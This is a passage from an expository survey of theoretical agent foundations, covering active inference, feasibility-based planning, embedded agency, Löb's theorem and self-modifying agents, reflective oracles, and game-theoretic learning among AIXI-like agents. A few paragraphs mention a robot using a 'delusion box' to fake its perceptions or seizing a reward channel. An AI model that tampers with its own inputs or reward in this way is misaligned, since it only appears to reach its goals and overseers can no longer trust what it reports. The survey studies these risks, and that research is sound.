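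The standard scheme can fail on a two-step task. One door leads to the left or right room with equal probability, and the robot then earns 1 for pressing grey in the left room or red in the right. Another door earns it 0.6 whatever it does next. A robot that looked at the walls before pressing would always earn 1 through the first door. The standard scheme considers only fixed plans, and those that use the first door, such as "first door, then grey", have an expected reward of 0.5, so it chooses the other door. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this scheme maximises reward over any finite horizon. Their proofs assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the reward.

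The extra expressiveness therefore disappears in the same limit in which active inference agrees with reward maximisation. The risk of delusion depends on what C covers. If it covers observations, a robot with a delusion box can match C by showing itself green walls nine times in ten. If C instead covers states in a model, the robot needs what Hibbard's agent needs, a model that distinguishes the room from what the robot sees of it.

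In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) also state goals as preferences over distributions, in this case of whole experiences, and then derive the states from the goal. If you only want to walk to the park, all routes there belong to one state, but if you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café become a separate state. Such preferences can rank lotteries in ways that no expected reward can. Deriving states from the goal also reverses the usual order of design, in which a designer has to find a reward that fits states somebody else has chosen.

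### Planning by what is reachable

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to drop reward maximisation altogether. They argue that rewards are hard to define in worlds with many variables, and that a stored value becomes useless when the reward or the world changes. In place of a reward, their agent has a goal function f_g, the probability that an action in a state achieves the goal, and a constraint function f_c, the probability that it breaks no constraint. It maximises its feasibility κ, the chance of reaching the goal before violating a constraint:

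$$\kappa(x) = \max_a\Big[\,f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\,f_c \sum_{x'} P(x'\mid x,a)\,\kappa(x')\Big]$$

Suppose the goal is to be in the right room, and each attempt to open the sticky door has a 5% chance of causing a forbidden scratch. In the right room, κ is 1. In the left room, κ satisfies κ = 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1κ), so it is about 0.945.

This is a Bellman equation in which the first term, f_g f_c, takes the place of the reward and (1 − f_g) f_c takes the place of the discount. Bowling and colleagues' Markov rewards already let the discount vary with the step, so they can express feasibility exactly. Ringstrom and Schrater add only a strict priority, which no single reward fully reproduces. Their agent picks the fastest of the policies with the highest feasibility. Otherwise, the proposal expresses less than reward does, because it covers only goals that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve.

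Its real advantage is in what Ringstrom and Schrater's agent stores. The value 0.945 is the agent's chance of success, whereas the same number would mean little if it combined rewards and penalties. The agent also records where and when each plan succeeds or fails. For the sticky door, it succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.855, on the second with probability 0.081 and on the third with probability 0.008. If the battery lasts for only two attempts, the robot can add the first two probabilities to find that its chance has fallen to 0.936, without planning again. It can also join plans end to end, because it has recorded where each one stops, which is where the next one starts.

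Ringstrom and Schrater's main example is a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst, and needs a key to open a mountain pass. A grid of 400 squares, 20 levels of thirst and three yes-or-no facts about what the badger has collected give 64,000 combined states. They prove that one can plan the badger's walking separately and then combine it with predictions about its thirst and what it has collected. The theorem requires these other variables to change in the same way whichever route the badger takes, as when thirst grows steadily until the badger reaches the lake.

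Ringstrom and Schrater go further and call the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress, because nobody has found a way to break down values that would solve a game as complex as *The Legend of Zelda*. Their objection concerns how reward-maximising agents store what they know, so it isn't a counterexample to the hypothesis. Alice also still has to write f_g. Because she writes it over the states of a model, the agent has no reward channel to seize. But if the robot judges which room it is in by the colour it sees, a delusion box can still make it conclude that it has arrived.

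## Can an agent be modelled as part of its own world?

In the standard loop, a delusion box can change what the robot perceives, but nothing in the flat can alter the program that chooses its actions. That program runs outside the world, no time passes while it computes, and it affects the world only through a fixed list of actions. This is a form of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. A real robot is more like a character inside the game, because its program runs on a chip in the flat, where water could damage it.

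### What the standard loop leaves out

Suppose a pipe above the robot's computer is about to leak, and the water will make the robot press the grey button forever. AIXI's formula can't describe this directly, because it takes a maximum at every future step, which assumes that AIXI will still be choosing. But the class of environments it considers includes one that ignores the buttons after the leak and responds as if the robot had pressed grey, so AIXI can still predict the same rewards. Until something similar has happened, though, AIXI has little reason to connect the computer under the pipe with its own choices.

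Self-modification causes a different problem. Suppose a shopkeeper will sell the robot a battery on credit only if he can read its program and see that it will pay tomorrow. The robot would have to rewrite its program, and AIXI's actions don't include that. Adding a "rewrite" action isn't enough, because the formula would still treat tomorrow's choice as AIXI's, when the new program will make it.

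An agent's computation also has physical effects. AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limited computing time, evaluates its whole list of programs at every step. If a neighbour cuts off the electricity whenever the computer runs hot, AIXItl can't reduce its computation to keep the power on.

Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent. It has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, it is smaller than its world, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. Being smaller than its world undermines realizability, the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. The robot's memory can't hold a complete, detailed model of the flat, because the memory is part of the flat. A short description of the laws of physics might fit, but the robot couldn't work out most of their consequences, and Bayes' rule requires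 a probability for each observation under every hypothesis.

Without realizability, beliefs can go wrong in ways that more data doesn't fix. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about the door, that it sticks one time in four and that it sticks three times in four. In fact it sticks half the time. Each attempt is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between the hypotheses by three, so the robot swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

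Even if every hypothesis is false, a Bayesian predictor's total error is bounded relative to that of each hypothesis it considers. If it initially gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/8, its total error, measured by the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened, exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 3 bits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known results about AIXI's actions provide no such guarantee.

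One objection to AIXI is that it succeeds by being much larger than the world it learns about. An embedded agent can't use that method, even approximately, for some of its problems, such as reasoning about itself. The objection is not that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory can explain something without being a usable program.

### Choosing an action you can already predict

An agent that understands its own workings may be able to predict what it will do, which makes the alternatives hard to evaluate. If the robot is certain that it will press grey, the probability of pressing red is zero, and the expected reward given that it presses red is zero divided by zero.

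An agent that reasons by proof can choose the worse option, as well as fail to reach an answer. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking $5 earns more, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes $5.

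The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So if P has a proof, P is true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent takes $5.

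Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased this version by making $10 the default. In a more symmetrical version, the agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. They treat the example as a case of a more general problem, in which an agent avoids an action because of a false belief about its consequences and so never gets the evidence to correct that belief.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

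The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Theorists had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found no detailed analysis of it. They study an agent called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's method to the whole record of actions and percepts. AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, whereas joint AIXI's programs have to print the actions too. If ξ is the universal distribution over such records, joint AIXI predicts the next percept e after the history h and the action a by

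$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does. The difference is that its own action now counts as evidence. Suppose the robot has one step left, grey pays 0.3 for certain, and two hypotheses remain:

| | Weight | Probability that the robot presses red | Red pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hypothesis D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that does not predict its own actions expects 0.5 from red and presses it. For joint AIXI, pressing red would raise the weight of C to 0.9, because C predicted that press. Red would therefore be worth 0.1, so joint AIXI presses grey. This reasoning is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way.

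### An environment that copies

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because the total probability its mixture gives to the true percepts never falls below the prior weight of the program that copies each action to the reward.

Joint AIXI has no such floor. The proof uses a result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before and the other bits are arbitrary. For some of these sequences, the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the copied bit falls below 1 by at least some fixed margin infinitely often.

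Programs that stop printing cause the trouble. An adversary can exploit them by picking a number n and building a string one bit at a time. At each step, if programs with a total weight above 2⁻ⁿ would print the same next bit, the adversary adds the opposite bit. Each addition eliminates more than 2⁻ⁿ of the weight, so the process must end. At that point, the programs that would print anything further have a total weight of at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. But a short program can follow the same procedure, print the string and then print nothing more. It needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes roughly 2 log₂ n bits to specify. For large n, this program far outweighs all those that continue, so the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to the sequence having ended.

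The adversary then continues the sequence anyway and adds another such string with a larger n. Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many of these strings and write every bit twice, so that the second copy serves as the percept. A fixed share of the doubt about whether the sequence will continue falls between an action and its percept. Each time, the total probability that joint AIXI has given to the true percepts shrinks by at least a fixed factor, so it tends to zero.

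Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses don't have to predict the actions. In joint AIXI, the hypothesis "the actions are coin tosses and the percepts copy them" loses half its weight at every action, so programs that predict more of the actions and then stop can end up with more weight. The adversary's full sequence must be uncomputable, because Solomonoff's method would otherwise learn to predict it.

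The failure is limited because almost all of the missing probability goes to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues note that someone who only wants to know which bit is more likely can still use the method. Normalising the predictions removes the doubt about whether the sequence will continue. If the predictor gives 0.3 to the copied bit, 0.0001 to the other bit and the rest to the end of the sequence, dividing by 0.3001 raises the copied bit's probability to more than 0.999.

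Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does, as long as the percepts continue forever. The theorem gives no rate of learning, and they doubt that it extends to random environments, though the question is open. Normalising also rules out in advance the possibility that the percepts might stop. This is a drawback for an agent that is part of its world, because a leaking pipe, for example, could destroy a robot's computer and end its percepts.

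Another option is to let each hypothesis predict percepts from actions, but to update its weight only when percepts arrive. In the two-hypothesis example, C and D would then keep equal weights, and red would be worth 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter, who mention this mixture only as an aside, show that it always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI gives them, so it also learns to copy.

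None of these results proves that joint AIXI acts badly. They rely on actions chosen by an adversary, and joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence when it chooses its own. Its behaviour is hard to determine because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them is guaranteed to describe that behaviour correctly. As of 2025, Wyeth and Hutter didn't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They favour a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which removes this mismatch in computability.

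Joint AIXI also addresses only part of the problem. It models its actions as events that follow the same laws as everything else, but water still can't damage its program, and its thinking still takes no time.

### An agent made of the world's own bits

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go much further. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, while an outside machine still runs it. This already changes what an agent can achieve, because for any program there is a world that identifies its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other program a reward of 1. In the standard loop, an environment can respond only to the agent's actions, so it must treat two programs the same way if they behave identically.

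They then remove the outside machine. The agent becomes a region of the world's memory whose contents at step t are π_t, and the world does all the computing. With ρ for the probability of each new state of that region, u for utility and γ_t for the weight of step t, the value of the agent's history so far is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

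The formula contains no actions or percepts. The designer makes the only choice by setting the initial contents π₁, which may have at most l bits. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value.

This automatically takes into account the time spent thinking. Suppose one program spends 50 steps working out a perfect plan and then receives a reward of 1 at every step, while another follows a crude rule and receives 0.5 at every step from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first program's total discounted reward is about 0.05 and the second's is 5. AIXI never faces this trade-off because its plans take no time to compute.

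Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The designer sets the cells in one square, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that a certain pattern in that square, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart, so a successful agent may have to learn to avoid them. After the first few steps, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may no longer be clear.

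Orseau and Ring claim that their equation captures exactly what people trying to build general AI are aiming for. Wyeth and Hutter reply that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their objection seems right, since nothing in the formula requires the best initial bits to perceive, learn or choose. If a thick wall protected the heart best, the wall would be the optimal agent. Demski and Garrabrant add that the definition relies on a superintelligent designer who views the world from outside, which no embedded agent can do. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which stands for our whole universe.

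The formula also doesn't explain how an agent could find itself in its own model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem naturalised induction. One proposal is for the agent to combine a hypothesis about the universe with a "bridging hypothesis" that connects events in it to the agent's own experience. Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is a more elaborate attempt. Its hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent a special place, and the agent considers which programs that universe is running, including the agent's own. Each hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions, so it can leave open details that the agent is too small to model. The agent then plans for the worst distribution in the set. Wyeth and Hutter consider the theory too large a departure from AIXI to include in their analysis.

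### A program that rewrites itself

Orseau and Ring leave any reasoning about self-modification to whichever program scores highest. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) specifies that reasoning. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary learning program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, the resources each computation uses, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher tries out new programs together with proofs about them. When it proves that switching to a new program now has a higher expected utility than carrying on with the old one, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the software, including the searcher.

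The machine doesn't always have to calculate the utilities. If a rewrite makes a subroutine twice as fast, it may be enough to prove that the time saved over the machine's life exceeds the time needed to switch.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. Continuing with the old program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better than continuing also shows that it is better than waiting. But the rewrite is compared only with what the old searcher would have gone on to find, which is a low standard if that searcher is poor.

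The search can be extremely slow. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that depends on the program's length. If the program that finds the proof consists of 100 binary instructions, its share is about one part in 10³⁰. Schmidhuber notes that this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, and that the machine could rewrite the searcher to reduce it. The machine would first have to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

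The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either. This isn't convincing, because people constantly adopt improvements based on tests, without proof.

### Why a machine can't simply trust its own proofs

Allowing only proven rewrites leads to a deeper problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. The machine has a default action, such as doing nothing, and accepts another action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high. Suppose it considers installing a successor of the same design, whose default is at least as good as its own. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good, so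 the replacement seems safe.

To approve it, however, the machine has to prove that it is safe. It knows that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does. It still needs to show that what the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal theory T, then for every relevant statement φ, T must prove

$$\text{“}\varphi\text{ has a proof in }T\text{”}\;\rightarrow\;\varphi$$

If T proves the line above when φ is "0 = 1", it proves its own consistency. Gödel showed that a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. More generally, by Löb's theorem, whenever T proves the line above for some φ, it also proves φ itself. T would therefore prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as the default, even if the action is disastrous.

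This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, they showed that such an agent can trust only a reasoner whose formal system is strictly weaker than its own. The obstacle suggests that a machine of this kind may be unable to approve even obviously safe rewrites. It doesn't refute Schmidhuber's theorem, which says that any rewrite the machine makes will be good.

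Simply letting the robot trust its successors creates the opposite problem. Suppose its only goal is that someone eventually presses a certain button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. At the next step it reasons the same way, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. If the robot uses a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

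The simplest way round the obstacle is a hierarchy of theories, each of which can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. A machine that starts at level seven can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising sequence, in which each theory can prove that the next one up is trustworthy, but only for statements that some property holds at every time, where a program can check each case. "The robot never enters the cupboard" can have this form, but "someone will eventually press the button" doesn't. This sequence allows rewrites to continue indefinitely. It also works for discounted utility, because one can bound how much the distant future contributes and so compare utilities with finite calculations.

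It isn't clear how much of this depends on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox. However, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't prove that such agents would preserve their own design, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

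## Can an agent model others as capable as itself?

Suppose a second robot moves into the flat, and both robots run AIXI. Each robot is then part of the other's environment. But AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can compute AIXI. So realizability, the condition that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses, is not guaranteed for either robot. If it fails, the theorem that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour no longer applies, though the robots may still predict each other well by luck.

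Adding AIXI to the class of hypotheses doesn't solve this. The ideal agent for the larger class has different beliefs, so it may behave differently from AIXI and may again be missing from the class. The robots need a class that already contains the ideal agents for that class.

### A grain of truth

Game theorists met this problem before AIXI existed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players who repeat a game forever could learn to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees the others' moves and plays the best response to their beliefs about the others' policies. If those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive weight, however small,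 to the others' actual policies, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε above zero.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which policies in the class other agents follow. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. Two robots each cooperate or defect at each step. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other robot gets 0. The class contains every policy of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one where t is infinite. A robot that expects an opponent from this class does best to cooperate until it thinks a defection is close and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class.

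Once the class includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, a robot's best policy may lie outside the class. A robot that has defected and seen the other defect in reply may be facing tit-for-tat, so it may do best to cooperate again to find out, which no policy in the class does. For more than twenty years researchers knew only small classes that avoided this problem, and several theorems showed that larger ones couldn't combine certain desirable properties.

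### An oracle that answers questions about itself

If two robots try to predict each other by running each other's programs, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proposed that the robots instead consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability above p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. The programs can toss coins and consult the oracle themselves.

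The oracle can avoid paradox because it may answer at random when a program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and only then. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is above one half, the oracle must always say yes, so the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − q is below one half, the oracle must always say no, so the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent answer is therefore a fair coin toss, which makes the program output 1 with probability one half.

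The oracle has more freedom with programs that may run forever. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. It divides the missing probability, which caused trouble for AIXI, between the outputs 0 and 1, and does so consistently for every program that queries it.

The same freedom stops anyone from using the oracle to find out whether programs halt. Take a program that outputs 1 if some other program halts and outputs nothing otherwise. The oracle has to return yes if the other program halts, but it may also return yes if the other program doesn't.

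The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approaches one step by step. It lists every possible question, and at stage k it gives provisional answers to the first k of them, as probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs the questions are about for k steps to check that they don't contradict the answers. If it can't extend the current answers to the next stage, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the procedure changes each choice only finitely many times, and the answers converge. Some reflective oracles are therefore limit computable.

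### Agents and environments on the same level

If agents and environments can both consult the same oracle, the resulting class of environments contains every computable environment and some others. It also contains its own universal mixture, because the oracle fills in any missing probability.

The best policy for each environment in the class is computable with the oracle as well, because the oracle deals with the ties that make AIXI hard to compute. To choose between grey and red, the robot writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

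$$\tfrac12\big[\,V(\text{grey}) - V(\text{red}) + 1\,\big]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If grey is worth 0.5 and red 0.44, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.53, so the oracle says yes and the robot presses grey. If the values are equal, the oracle may say anything, but both buttons are then optimal.

Reflective AIXI, an ideal agent for this class, can therefore be part of an environment in the class. If both robots in the flat run it, each one's hypotheses include the other. Wyeth and Hutter add that if the oracle is limit computable, reflective AIXI is too, with no margin of error in the value, a result nobody has shown for AIXI.

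### What the players learn

If the players know the game but not each other's policies, they can learn to play an equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, prove this for repeated games with computable payoffs. The players start with beliefs that cover every policy computable with the oracle, and their play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper claimed a similar result without a full proof, and wrongly required the players to know that the others were Bayesian too.

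In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. It is hard to explain how Bayesian learners would reach this equilibrium, because a player who thinks the other is even slightly more likely to choose heads than tails strictly prefers one side and has no reason to randomise. Yet Wyeth and colleagues show that players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing each side with nearly equal probability. The randomness comes from the oracle, which may break exact ties at random.

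Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that learning should fail in such games. After a tiny random change to the payoffs, a player's two options almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise. They must then either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their framework excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. This is a valid way around the theorem, but it relies heavily on the oracle, since ordinary learners have nothing that would adjust their beliefs until two options have exactly equal value.

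Another impossibility theorem, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomising policy might take. The new class violates this assumption. One of its policies queries the oracle at step t for the action that the t-th program in a complete list would take, then does the opposite. No deterministic policy in the class can match it at every step, because each one appears somewhere in the list, and the t-th program's action differs from this policy's at step t.

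Bayesian players may never reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues construct an example from matching pennies. The player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but because of their dogmatic priors, both believe that any departure from their own pattern would bring a reward of 0 for ever. Both also give some probability to the truth, so having this "grain of truth" does not guarantee an equilibrium when the game is unknown.

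Thompson sampling removes this obstacle, as it does for a single agent. If every player uses it over the new class, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know at first that anyone else exists, and they can all follow limit-computable policies. Wyeth and colleagues note that the prior weights must add up to 1 for a player to sample from them reliably, whereas the usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1.

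Even when play converges, the players don't learn what would happen after moves nobody makes, so they may respond badly if someone does make one. They also don't necessarily learn to cooperate. Leike points out that two Thompson samplers may end up always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, since this is also a Nash equilibrium, and that the outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Choosing the oracle

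A reflective oracle also settles which equilibrium the players expect. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and they can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Each asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to take, and takes that side. Three outcomes are consistent with a reflective oracle: both go left, both go right, or both toss fair coins. If the robots consult different oracles, one that answers "left" and one that answers "right", they will block each other, although each oracle is consistent by itself.

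The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that all agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems most natural when an agent predicts only itself.

### An agent that predicts its own choices

AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced, looks only one action ahead and predicts the rest. The idea comes from programs such as MuZero, which learns to play games by training a neural network to predict the moves that its own search will choose. Self-AIXI has a mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies, which learns from the agent's own past actions. It chooses

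$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected value of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what ζ expected. The policy mixture then learns from this choice, so later predictions can assume better behaviour. In experiments with simple approximations of both agents, Catt and colleagues found that Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

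Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's expected value converges to AIXI's, but their proof needs two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. They gave no class of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle do. The second assumption limits how far the agent's expected behaviour may fall short of optimal after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion.

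In his counterexample, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.6 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it is more than 60% confident that it will swim. If it is less confident, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. The occasional random actions that Kim and Lee add to Self-AIXI would eventually make it jump in.

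Planning every future action has a drawback too. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear accident, and radiation in one room makes it press the wrong buttons. If its record contains the buttons it actually pressed, AIXI will treat them as its own choices and keep going back into the room, each time planning to behave better. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. Wyeth sees a trade-off between this self-doubt and the self-trust that gets the swimmer into the water.

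Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, also looks one action ahead, but it uses a single mixture for both actions and percepts, with a reflective oracle. The probability this mixture gives any history is within a constant factor of the probability that two separate mixtures would give it. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the same way, but he has marked the proof as broken.

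### Cooperation between similar agents

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) links the two by defining a universe as a rule that generates the whole history, including the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An embedded Bayesian agent gives weights to universes and, like joint AIXI, updates those weights on both its actions and its percepts. The paper mainly examines what this implies when the universe contains similar agents.

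Suppose the two robots play the prisoner's dilemma once, and the first believes with probability s that the second will make the same choice. If it cooperates, it expects a payoff of 2s. If it defects, it expects s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. It therefore cooperates when s is above 3/4. If the robots are exact copies, s is 1, and cooperating is worth 2 while defecting is worth 1.

A causal decision theorist would object that one robot's choice doesn't affect the other's. Whatever the second robot does, the first gets 1 more by defecting. An evidential decision theorist would reply that the robot shouldn't treat its copy's choice as fixed, because it can't defect while its copy cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is the rational one for an agent that is part of its world. Their mathematics shows what such an agent would do, but a causal theorist can accept that result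 and still call the choice a mistake.

Much of the earlier work on cooperation between similar programs let them read each other's code or told them how similar they were. An embedded Bayesian agent has to infer the similarity. A simplicity prior helps, because describing a universe with two copies of one program takes only that program and an instruction to run it twice. Suppose the instruction takes 20 bits. Universes with copies then start with roughly a millionth of the combined weight of universes in which the second agent runs some other program. If another program would match the first agent's choice half the time, each match doubles the odds that the two are copies. After 25 matches, the odds are about 32 to 1.

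Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal simplicity prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They conclude that reasoning from similarity follows from Ockham's razor and isn't an extra assumption. But the policy may not carry enough information to make the agent cooperate. If s is 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1.8, so the robot defects.

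They also define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given how similar the agents actually are. Exact copies that both cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are in an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

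By the main convergence theorem, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reaching an embedded equilibrium takes further conditions. In a subjective equilibrium, a robot that always cooperates may do so because it wrongly believes the other robot is similar to it, and it never observes what would accompany a defection. Two robots that always defect can also be in a subjective equilibrium if each believes the other would defect regardless of its own action. The theorem allows cooperation that classical game theory excludes, but it doesn't imply that similar agents will cooperate.

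Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor to supply the grain of truth. This predictor covers all computable universes, as well as universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It is an alternative to reflective oracles, and like them it replaces the endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict" with beliefs that are already consistent with one another.

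### Unlimited computation

All these agents have unlimited time to think. Even a limit-computable agent may still be revising its first prediction long after the other robot has moved. Two real robots with equal computers can't each simulate the other in full and still have time to act. Wyeth and colleagues observe that people have limited computing power, so any chain of mutual prediction must end at some point, and they offer reflective oracles as one possible model of where it ends. But the oracle supplies the consistent answer without the agent having to compute it, so the model doesn't explain how a limited agent should find that answer, or how far it should go before giving up.

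Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation. An agent with AIXI's powers would never need a calculator or a notepad, so the theory offers little guidance on when to use one. Wyeth and Hutter also consider it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat self-improvement, since faster hardware would not help an agent whose thinking already takes no time.

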